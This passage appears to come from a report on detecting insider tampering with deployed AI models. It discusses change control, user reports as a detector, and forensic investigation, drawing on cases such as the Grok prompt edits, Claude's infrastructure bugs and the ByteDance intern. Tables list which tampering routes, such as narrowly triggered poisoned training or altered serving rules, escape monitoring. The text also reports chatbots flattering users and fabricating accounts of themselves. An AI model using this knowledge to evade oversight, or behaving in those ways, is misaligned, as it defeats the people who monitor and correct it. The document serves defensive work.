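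A ten-point tolerance would be far too loose for detecting tampering. The paired design is more useful because the two versions disagreed on only about ten patients, so a reviewer could examine every one.

These plans guard against a company's honest mistakes. The FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes a company makes under its plan, so an insider who works within the plan faces only the company's own checks. A chatbot also has thousands of behaviors to track instead of two accuracy figures. The most useful rule to copy is that changing the plan generally requires new authorization, because otherwise an insider could loosen a tolerance and use it later. The plan also has to be specific, since one that allowed "improvements to tone" would cover almost anything. The EU's AI Act exempts changes defined in advance from a new assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that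 the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be.

### What AI companies publish about updates

AI companies' public notes give much less detail. None of OpenAI's entries for the five Instant updates includes a measurement. An entry from November 2024 identifies who received a new version of GPT-4o mini but not what changed. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to tell users exactly how responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such changes was still a research problem. The April 2025 entry for the sycophantic GPT-4o mentioned memory, science problems and "subtle changes" to how the model responds, but not the new training signal from users' ratings.

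Outsiders can also lose access to the old version they would need for a comparison. OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026 and moved existing conversations to newer ones.

Anthropic gives API customers a firmer baseline by promising, in *Model IDs and versioning*, that each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights and configuration and that an updated version gets a new ID. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. On the same page, Anthropic tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of unexpected differences. That is probably true, but an insider who had altered the serving code would want customers to believe the same thing. An outside monitor may detect such a change but never learn its cause, as with the unexplained endpoint changes of 2025.

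Published system prompts have a similar gap. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on, so users in those chats can't check whether the prompt is the approved one. The notes for a model also may not cover the products built on it, such as Claude Code, whose answers got worse in 2026 while the API was unaffected.

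Companies could narrow these gaps without revealing much. They could publish a dated entry for every change to routing or sampling, and a hash of every system prompt in use. An auditor could later use the hash to check that the company had used the prompt it claimed.

### Speed, compute and emergencies

The extra training runs take the most resources. An update with four parts needs six runs instead of one, or ten if engineers also test each part alone. The runs can happen in parallel and repeat only the post-training, but they still take a lot of compute for a large model. Running two versions side by side adds little compute because each user gets only one answer, although splitting the traffic uses the servers less efficiently. Storing the old versions takes few resources. A week of side-by-side traffic would fit monthly releases, but not releases every few days.

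Heavy procedures can also discourage updates. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment under European rules often leads manufacturers to sell AI devices that never change. It adds that change plans help only with changes a company can foresee. Developers can't foresee new jailbreaks, so these plans wouldn't cover the updates needed to fix them.

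The strongest objection to strict change control is that it delays safety fixes. If OpenAI had needed a week of comparisons before correcting the sycophantic GPT-4o, hundreds of millions of people would have kept using the faulty version for that week.

An emergency route answers most of this objection. If the previous approved version doesn't have the same flaw, returning to it needs no new review, because reviewers have already signed it. For a new fix, two people from different teams could approve a narrow change that expires after, say, 72 hours unless it passes the full review. The old reference should stay in force until the change passes, so that an emergency change can't become the baseline unnoticed. Expiry could remove a real safety fix if the reviewers are slow, which gives them a reason to hurry. An insider could still invent an emergency, but would get only three days of cover,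 and the log would record who asked for it.

### Which insider routes gain most from an update

Routine updates give the most cover to poisoned training, because an update needs new training data, its effects are hard to predict, and the updated model becomes the reference for the next comparison. Tampering with serving is the next easiest to hide, because routine serving changes are frequent and often happen without a new version number.

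| Route | Cover that an update provides | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | Very high: new data, new weights and a new reference all arrive together | Versions with each change left out, and comparison with fixed old versions |
| Swapped weights | High between the last test and the signature | Hashing the candidate before testing and signing only that hash |
| Altered conversion | High if the conversion recipe changes too, otherwise low | Approving changes to the recipe separately |
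| Altered serving | High, because engineers can call almost any difference an infrastructure update | Written predictions and a log entry for every change to settings or routing |
| Altered system prompt | Low for one edit, since reviewers can read the difference, but higher for many small ones | Comparing each prompt with a fixed old one as well as the last |
| Altered evidence | High if the tests, grader or tolerances change with the model | Changing them only between model releases, with separate approval |

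## Using user reports as a detector

People will use an updated model in ways that no reviewer tried, however careful the review. They get answers through the full serving path, and they can recognize a strange answer without a scoring rule. But each of them sees only a few answers and has no reference model to compare them with. Two sets of events in 2025 illustrate when user reports expose a change. Users caught altered instructions in xAI's chatbot Grok, while they complained about Anthropic's Claude for weeks before the company found out why.

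### Grok in February, May and July 2025

Grok answers questions on the social network X, which xAI owns. Anyone can tag it in a post, and its replies are public, so thousands of people can compare and discuss odd ones.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and then asked to see its reasoning. This revealed an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreads misinformation, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to Babuschkin, an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture added it without asking anyone, and Musk wasn't involved. eWeek adds that code reviewers missed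 the change. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users read Grok's prompts. He was partly right, since the instruction affected only one kind of question and few people would have inferred it from the answers alone. But xAI's own review had already failed to stop the instruction.

The change in May was much more obvious. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone edited the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then replied to many unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that journalists, courts and human rights groups widely dispute. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how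 often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users and reporters noticed the same day. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours, that someone deleted many of them, and that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI then posted a statement, which VentureBeat reprints. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had circumvented the company's code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees couldn't edit a prompt without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review.

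The July episode began with an approved change. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI edited the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users were accusing the chatbot of leaning right by the morning of July 8. That day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

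xAI blamed a different change. In the account quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a code update at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 had brought outdated instructions back into use. Among other things, they told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend politically correct people and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI found these lines by experimenting with the instructions and removing some of them. The update was live for 16 hours before the company took the bot offline.

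### How xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a review by a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in November 2025 that only xAI and Anthropic did so out of eight companies. But the published prompts were not always the deployed ones. Willison, a software developer who follows these releases closely, found that the lines xAI blamed for the July episode had never appeared in its public repository. Readers had therefore been scrutinizing the wrong text, if xAI's explanation is right. Willison had at first blamed the published lines, and NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the directive about politically incorrect claims on July 8.

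Staff updated the repository by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically with every deployment. That would have closed the gap only if the automation also covered old instructions in other code. In late October 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the repository had last changed on September 2. A 2026 listing, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, dates the latest change to six months earlier. It seems unlikely that xAI left its prompts unchanged for half a year, so it probably stopped publishing the changes.

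There is less evidence about the other two promises. No outsider can see whether the review checks improved, and xAI doesn't mention in its account of July whether anyone reviewed the code update. As for monitoring, xAI says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot stayed online until about 3 PM Pacific time, at least three hours later.

In November 2025, Grok began to praise Musk excessively, and xAI again deleted posts after the public had seen them. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*, one reply claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* found that Grok's private chatbot gave a different answer, so the behavior seemed limited to X. xAI had updated the published prompts three days earlier, but nothing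 in them clearly explained the praise.

### Claude in August and September 2025

The three infrastructure faults that affected Claude in 2025 were much harder to recognize. The first began on August 5, when routing software started sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Some users complained in early August, but according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on September 17, the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

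Two more faults followed on August 25 and 26. A wrong setting on one type of chip made Claude occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make errors in code. A compiler bug sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Engineers had unknowingly been suppressing that bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a related problem, and they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause.

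On August 29, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 16% on August 31. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic began a proper investigation in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent.

Users' experiences contradicted each other because the bugs affected them unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while less than 0.0004% of requests through Google's cloud platform were misrouted. The compiler bug could affect a prompt on one attempt and not on the next, and could appear or disappear depending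 on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

Anthropic's tests were not sensitive enough to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Detailed user reports helped supply information that the privacy controls withheld, and Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), thanks users for helping to identify and isolate the bugs.

The company then developed tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and began running quality tests continuously on the production servers. It added a check for unexpected characters before each deployment, and promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. In the postmortem, it still asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because tests and monitoring had not been enough.

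Nobody had tampered with Claude. But an insider who degraded or redirected 0.8% of requests could hope for the same few weeks of quiet.

### Why some changes surface in hours and others in weeks

| Change | What users saw | Time until the company stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 14 | One political topic in unrelated public replies | A few hours |
| Grok, July 7 | Praise for Hitler in public replies | 16 hours |
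| Claude, wrong chip setting | Occasional foreign characters or broken code | 3–8 days, depending on the model |
| Claude, compiler bug | Occasional poor word choices | 10–18 days, depending on the model |
| Claude, routing error | Somewhat worse answers for a minority | 30 days |

People noticed the behavior quickly when it was frequent, public and plainly out of place. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which lasted only days, is an example. Foreign characters are also odd, but they appeared only occasionally and in private conversations.

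A small calculation shows why a faint fault disappears among ordinary complaints. Suppose a service gives N answers a day, a fault affects a share a of them, users complain about a fraction b of normal answers, and they complain about a fraction c of faulty ones. The expected number of complaints is

$$R = N\,[(1-a)\,b + a\,c]$$

Suppose a model gives 10 million answers a day, and users complain about one in 10,000 normal answers and one in 1,000 faulty ones. (Anthropic hasn't published its real rates.) Without a fault, there are 1,000 complaints a day. A fault in 0.8% of answers raises this to 1,072, which nobody would notice if the count normally varies by about 100 from day to day. A fault in 16% of answers raises it to 2,440.

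Grouping the complaints makes the fault easier to detect. If the faulty 0.8% all come from the same servers, daily complaints from those servers would rise from eight to 80. Searching many groups causes some false alarms, but with 125 groups of that size and an alarm at 20 complaints a day, an unchanged service would set one off only about once a month, assuming that the complaints are independent.

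Grouping reports won't help detect a behavior that appears in one request per million. At ten million requests a day, the model gives ten altered answers daily. If users complain about one in a thousand of these, the first complaint takes about 100 days to arrive, and staff will have received 100,000 others by then. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that users can recognize an altered answer. A government buyer who gets a well-argued recommendation of supplier Q has no reason to suspect that the approved model would usually have recommended P. A user whom the model flatters may give the answer a thumbs-up.

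The May change to Grok was easy to notice because it was clumsy. Platformer cites two computer scientists who noted that someone would edit the system prompt to change a bot's output very quickly, without regard for the effect on everything else. Platformer expected later interventions to become more subtle and more personalized. An instruction that took effect only when users asked about South Africa would have slanted answers to political questions, and many readers would have taken those answers for the chatbot's usual opinions.

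### Complaints when nothing has changed

Users also report a decline when the model has not changed. Suppose a model fails on 10% of questions, and a million people each ask it 20 questions in a day. The average user will see two failures, but about 43,000 will see five or more by chance. Some of them will conclude that the company has made the model worse, and other users will then take their own bad answers as evidence of this.

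After Anthropic published its postmortem, one commenter on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, thought the bugs had been much less common than the online complaints suggested. The commenter had noticed no problems while using Claude through Google's platform, where the routing error was almost absent. Other users had suspected Anthropic of cutting quality to save money, which the company denied (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

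Staff can separate many of the false alarms from the real ones by comparing complaint rates across servers. A viral post about declining quality should raise the rate about equally on every kind of server, while a hardware fault raises it in one group. A change to the system prompt also affects everyone at once, so when complaints rise everywhere, staff have to read what they are about. If many people independently describe the same odd topic, as they did with Grok in May, coincidence is unlikely. Vague complaints that the model has become "dumber" are weaker evidence, but they shouldn't be dismissed, since Anthropic traced such complaints about Claude Code in 2026 to real changes.

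Screenshots aren't reliable evidence, because users can crop out an earlier message that told the model what to say. Musk blamed the November praise on this kind of deliberate prompting. The chatbot's account of itself isn't reliable either. After the May incident, Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" had edited its prompt, and it gave a social scientist what it claimed was the altered text. Platformer warned against trusting either, since chatbots make things up. In February, Grok did reveal the real instruction, but this became solid evidence only when Babuschkin confirmed it.

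### A procedure for handling reports

1. Put a report button beside every answer. With the user's consent, it saves the exact conversation, the time, the model release, the server and the random seed.
2. Measure the normal complaint rate for each product over several weeks, including weekends and the days after a release.
3. Count complaints every day by start date, region, chip type, kind of customer and topic, and investigate any group that rises well above its normal rate.
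4. Compare the start of each rise with the log of approved changes.
5. Score the reported answers against the reference model, using the signed system prompt.
6. Tell the people who complained what staff found.

The consent screen should state who will read the conversation and how long the company will keep it. Anthropic's engineers could read only the conversations that users chose to submit, and a consent screen partly solves that problem. Business customers may not be free to share a conversation, so their administrators need a way to remove secrets before sending one. The customer should keep the original if possible, because an edited prompt no longer reproduces the answer.

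Matching complaints against the change log should be automatic. Anthropic had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes, so when complaints jumped on August 29, engineers didn't immediately trace them to that day's load-balancing change. A sharp rise in complaints with no matching log entry is the most suspicious sign of tampering, because somebody may have made a change without recording it. A matching entry doesn't rule out tampering, since an insider might choose the day of a routine release.

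One report with the model's answer saved can be more useful than many vague ones. If a government user reports a strange recommendation of supplier Q, staff can check that answer against the reference and then search the logs for similar requests. The user has found a trigger that a regression suite might have missed for years. This only works if reports reach someone outside the team that serves the model and are stored where that team can't edit them. Companies should also archive a model's offensive public posts before deleting them, because they may be the best evidence of what changed and when.

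Replying to users matters because people stop reporting if they never hear back. Staff can briefly tell the user that they found and fixed a fault, found no difference from the approved model, or are still investigating. If tampering seems possible, they should secure the logs before replying in any detail, because the details could warn an insider.

### Reports from staff

Colleagues can notice signs that users never see, such as an unreviewed prompt edit, an unexplained file on a production server or a manager's request to remove a test. When a narrow behavior is aimed at a few people, a suspicious colleague may be the only person who could notice it.

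Outsiders know little about how well companies handle such warnings. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) surveyed companies with 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, more than on any other subject in its contents list. The institute's earlier *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) recommended that Anthropic publish a full whistleblowing policy to match OpenAI's. In Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited Google's openness about its policy as an improvement. According to the same article, Meta was the only one of five American companies that still didn't answer the survey.

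A published reporting policy doesn't prove that employees use it or that the company protects those who do. To cover tampering, the policy should list unauthorized changes to models, prompts, logs and tests as things to report. The channel has to bypass the reporter's managers, because one of them may have ordered the change. One route should also lead outside the company's chain of command, to independent board members or a regulator. An anonymous option helps, but it can't hide the reporter's identity well when only three people could have seen the change.

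Staff also need permission to report weak evidence. An engineer who sees an unexplained setting will usually assume, often correctly, that someone had a good reason for it. If reports require proof of wrongdoing, that engineer will say nothing. Asking "did anyone approve this?" should be routine, and the security team should be able to answer from the signed log without revealing who asked.

### Which insider routes this catches

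Users expect different answers to the same question, so they attribute many small changes to chance. They also expect a model to feel different after an update, and an insider can more easily hide an unauthorized change when many users are already complaining about one. Reports are most useful for detecting changes that affect many people on a day when no change was planned.

| Route | Caught when | Missed when |
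|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training | The behavior appears in everyday conversations and strikes people as odd | It needs a rare trigger, or the people who get it are satisfied |
| Swapped weights | Many users notice a change on a day without a release | The new model is about as good, or reaches few users |
| Altered conversion | Staff group complaints by chip type and one build stands out | The loss of quality is faint and users blame bad luck |
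| Altered serving | The change affects a whole region, server group or product | A rule singles out a few customers who can't tell that their answers differ |
| Altered system prompt | The instruction shows up in unrelated answers, or users can read the deployed prompt | It affects only relevant answers, and the published prompt leaves it out |
| Altered evidence | A colleague reports it, or users have kept their own copies | The insider controls the report store or the change log |

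## Deciding whether a change was a bug, an approved update or tampering

A user report, a failed probe or an odd answer in replayed traffic can show that a deployed model has changed, but not why. Bugs and approved updates probably explain nearly all such changes. An investigator who always suspects sabotage will lose colleagues' cooperation, but always assuming a bug will give a saboteur time to delete the evidence. The safer approach is to follow the same order in every investigation, securing the evidence first and considering intent last.

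### The order of an investigation

1. Copy the logs, files and server memory before anyone repairs or restarts anything.
2. Confirm that the difference exceeds the noise floor.
3. Compare its start date with the signed record of approved changes.
4. Rebuild the deployed version on an isolated machine and replace one layer at a time with the reference until the behavior goes away.
5. Find out who changed that layer, from which account and with what approval.
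6. Judge whether the change was deliberate.

Staff should copy server memory first, because an adapter or steering vector may exist nowhere else and a restart would erase it. They should hash every copy and store it where the people who run the servers can't edit it. While they do this, they can protect users by sending requests to the previous approved version. A clean file on disk is weak evidence that nobody tampered with the model, because malware can restore the original afterward, as the SolarWinds malware did with a source file after every build.

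Logs are an obvious target for someone hiding tampering. *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of legal cases from an office of Beijing's Communist Party committee (中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室), describes an engineer whom a technology company laid off in 2022. Ten months later he logged in with his old administrator account, which nobody had closed, and changed the password. He deleted the company's data and the server's operation logs, which were stored on the server itself. He denied it until prosecutors found key evidence in the electronic records.

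At the third step, a matching entry in the record is only a lead, because it describes what an engineer meant to change, which may differ from what the change did. The entry explains the behavior only if undoing the change makes the behavior stop.

### Replacing one layer at a time

In the supplier example, the approved model recommends Q about 25% of the time, but government users are getting Q 87% of the time. Investigators copy everything from an affected server to an isolated machine and check that the copy also gives 87%. To test the weights alone, they convert the reference weights with the deployed conversion tools. To test the conversion alone, they convert the deployed weights with trusted tools. The results might look like this:

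| Layer replaced with the reference | Answers recommending Q |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Weights | 87% |
| Conversion | 86% |
| Serving | 25% |
| System prompt | 87% |

The cause is in the serving layer, and the investigators can narrow it down by restoring half of that layer's settings and files at a time. If one of 64 items is responsible, they will find it in six rounds.

Replacing one layer at a time can mislead when two layers are involved. If an altered prompt supplies the trigger for a behavior hidden in the weights, replacing either layer removes the behavior, so each looks like the sole cause. If both layers carry the behavior, as when an update hides it in both, replacing either one changes nothing. Investigators can tell these cases apart by also starting from the full reference and adding one deployed layer at a time. Four layers give 16 combinations, so testing them all with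 50 answers each takes 800 answers, which is plenty to distinguish a 25% rate of the behavior from an 87% rate. Detecting a three-point drop in coding quality might take 1,000 tasks per combination, or 16,000 in total.

If the behavior persists with all four reference layers in place, the approved version already contains it, and the investigators have to check older versions and the training record. If the copy never shows the behavior, it lacks something the real service has, such as a routing rule, a particular account type or an experiment that affects only some users.

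### The Claude Code complaints of March and April 2026

Anthropic's investigation of Claude Code ran into that last problem. The company eventually traced weeks of complaints to three changes, all of them approved:

| In effect | Approved change | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium, to shorten long pauses | It worked as designed, but users got worse answers |
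| March 26 to April 10 | Old reasoning deleted once from sessions idle for over an hour | A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful |
| April 16 to April 20 | A system prompt instruction to keep answers short | Coding quality fell |

The effort change and the caching bug overlapped for 12 days, and the prompt change began six days after the bug was gone. Each affected a different group of users, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't separate the complaints from normal variation, and neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems. It quickly confirmed that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, which left the software around the model as the remaining possible cause.

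Two unrelated experiments then hid the caching bug. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, partly because it appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour. Finding the cause took more than a week. The early evidence would have looked the same if an insider had written the code on purpose.

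The prompt instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually 100 in its final answer. Anthropic had found no harm from it in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect on a broader set of tests, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic didn't publish the number of tests or their normal variation, so chance could explain the drop. But removing one sentence has little downside, so weak evidence was enough to justify it.

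*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives first attributed the complaints to changes that improved speed and reduced token use, all listed in the public changelog. This was partly true, but it could not explain why Claude kept forgetting its own reasoning. An investigation that stopped at the first matching log entry would have left the bug behind the forgetting in place.

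### The outside audit

Without waiting for Anthropic, one heavy user analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls (benvanik, 2026, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*). InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo. Claude read 6.6 files for every file it edited between January 30 and February 12, but only 2.0 between March 8 and 23. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

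These are large changes, and they support the users' impression that Claude had become hastier. The audit's evidence for the cause is much weaker. It attributes the changes to a cut in the model's reasoning, partly because complaints grew as Anthropic began hiding that reasoning from session files in early March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affects only the display. He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. On February 9 the new Opus 4.6 model began setting its own thinking time, and in early March the default effort fell to medium. The effort and display changes happened within days of each other, so session files alone can't separate their effects.

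The baseline is also unreliable. In the audit's weekly figures, reads per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first and second weeks, within the period used as the healthy baseline. The user was also moving from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more, Claude itself wrote the analysis, and most of the January logs were missing because Claude had deleted them. Users could switch off the new thinking mode and set the effort back to high. Running the same tasks with each setting restored would have been a better test, similar to replacing one layer at a time but possible for an outsider.

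### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 and accused him of maliciously disrupting AI model training. The case concerns training rather than a deployed model, but it is one of the few in which a court has ruled on an insider's interference with AI work.

Fortune (2024) reported that social media posts put the damage at up to $10 million, which ByteDance called a serious exaggeration. According to the company's account in TechNode (2024), Tian altered code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources, and official projects were unaffected. ByteDance sued for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg's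 reading of the judgment. The court rejected ByteDance's full claim, and the company's appeal was pending in October 2026.

Tian admits that he deliberately stopped or stalled another intern's programs about five times in ten days, and says he did so because that intern had been stopping other people's. Former colleagues say that the interference affected two projects over four months. According to their account in 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), someone looking into a failed training run on July 30 happened to find altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a standard AI programming library. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used the machine, and the next day the team found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder. Neither Tian nor ByteDance had responded to this account when the article appeared.

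If the account is right, the change was in an installed library, so a review of the team's own code would not have shown it, but comparing the library's hash with that of the official release would have. The faults were intermittent and appeared on only a few machines, so for months the team could plausibly blame hardware, data or settings.

In August 2026, IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reported Beijing's first criminal conviction for damaging an AI model. An algorithm engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison. The act was deliberate, but its scale and motive are still in dispute despite the ruling. Investigators can't know at the start whether a case will reach a criminal court, so they should collect evidence that would satisfy one.

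### Signs of intent

Five signs help to separate malice from error, and each has an innocent explanation that investigators should rule out first.

| Sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| No approval matches the change | An engineer skipped the paperwork for a small fix |
| Logs are missing for the time of the change | An outage or a storage limit also erased unrelated logs |
| The change benefits one person or company | The training data already favored them |
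| It applies only under narrow conditions | It is an A/B test, a regional setting or a rare bug |
| Someone tried to conceal it | Automatic cleanup removed the files, or another experiment hid the fault |

The Claude Code changes show how two of these signs can appear without malice. The caching bug occurred only under narrow conditions, and some users were suspicious because less reasoning saves Anthropic computing power. But all three changes were approved, and there is no evidence that anyone tried to hide them.

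Investigators can combine signs by multiplying odds. Let T stand for tampering and E₁ and E₂ for two independent signs:

$$\frac{P(T \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\text{not } T \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid T)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } T)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid T)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } T)}$$

Suppose tampering causes one in 1,000 unexplained changes, so the odds of tampering start at 1 to 999. The change has no matching approval. Nearly all tampering lacks one, compared with 2% of innocent faults, so a missing approval is about 50 times as likely under tampering. The odds become 50 to 999, a probability of about 5%. The logs for that hour are also missing, which is true of 90% of tampering and 3% of innocent faults, a ratio of 30. The odds become 1,500 to 999, a probability of about 60%.

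The numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on whether engineers routinely record approvals. If they skip the approval record for 20% of innocent changes, a missing approval is only five times as likely under tampering as under an innocent change, and the probability of tampering after the first sign is 0.5% instead of 5%. The calculation also depends on the signs being independent. If one database failure could have erased both the approval and the logs, the missing logs might only double the odds, raising the probability from 5% to about 9%.

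A 5% chance of tampering is enough to justify keeping possible suspects away from the evidence, because this takes little effort and lost evidence may be impossible to recover. A 60% chance is far too low for an accusation, especially since the probability that a particular person tampered with the model is even lower.

### When "a rogue employee" is a convenient account

Companies can benefit from blaming one employee, as xAI did for two altered Grok prompts. Doing so makes the episode look resolved and protects whoever designed the controls that failed, as well as any executive who wanted the change.

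A company's claim that one employee acted alone deserves more doubt when the change benefits its owner or leaders, when the company doesn't explain how that person got past review, or when nobody outside has seen the evidence. Investigators should check whether someone told the employee to make the change, because a junior engineer who edits a prompt after a message from a manager leaves the same entry in the change log as one who acts alone. The account name in the log doesn't prove that the employee made the change, since an intruder with a stolen login or an AI agent using the employee's credentials would leave the same name.

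Blaming a bug can be as convenient as blaming one employee, but investigators should be able to test either explanation. If one employee acted alone, that person's access should have been enough to make the whole change, and nobody else should have approved it or known about it. If a bug was responsible, rerunning the recorded code and settings should reproduce the change.

### Who investigates when insiders are suspects

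The engineers who know a layer best are also the most able to have altered it. They can answer questions, but they shouldn't copy the evidence, run the replacement tests or attend meetings about suspects, because someone who caused the fault can keep investigators looking for a hardware problem for weeks. If executives are possible suspects, the investigators should report to independent board members. Those board members should also hire any outside lawyers and forensic specialists, since the company's usual law firm may take its instructions from a suspect.

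Outside evaluators are now more readily available. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

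These evaluators could do much of a tampering investigation. They could hold the outside copy of each approved release's hash, receive copies of the logs as servers write them, and repeat the replacement tests on their own machines. But their main job is to assess safety, and their agreed scope may not include searching employees' messages and logins. A company should settle the scope before an incident, because afterwards a suspect might help decide it. Evaluators also depend on the company for continued access, which could make them reluctant to accuse its leaders. Anyone with employee-like access is another possible insider threat, so evaluators should be able to read the reference and the logs but not change them.

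### What the company must report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition includes unauthorized modification of a model's weights, but only when it results in death or bodily injury. That clause would not cover a secret loyalty that investigators catch before it hurts anyone, or an altered system prompt, which leaves the weights unchanged.

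The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, it sets deadlines that start when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Kind of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
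| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An insider replacing a model's weights would probably count as a serious breach, though the code's examples are theft and cyberattacks. The five-day deadline for the first report is shorter than the time Anthropic needed to find one accidental bug. So a company may have to file that report before it knows whether anyone acted deliberately, then correct it in the follow-ups the code requires.

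Both sets of rules rely on the company to report itself, which is a weakness if an executive ordered the change. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting employees who work on serious safety risks when they report dangers to the authorities, and by requiring large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. The company must regularly brief its officers and directors on reports made through that channel, but it doesn't have to brief an officer or director on a report that accuses them.
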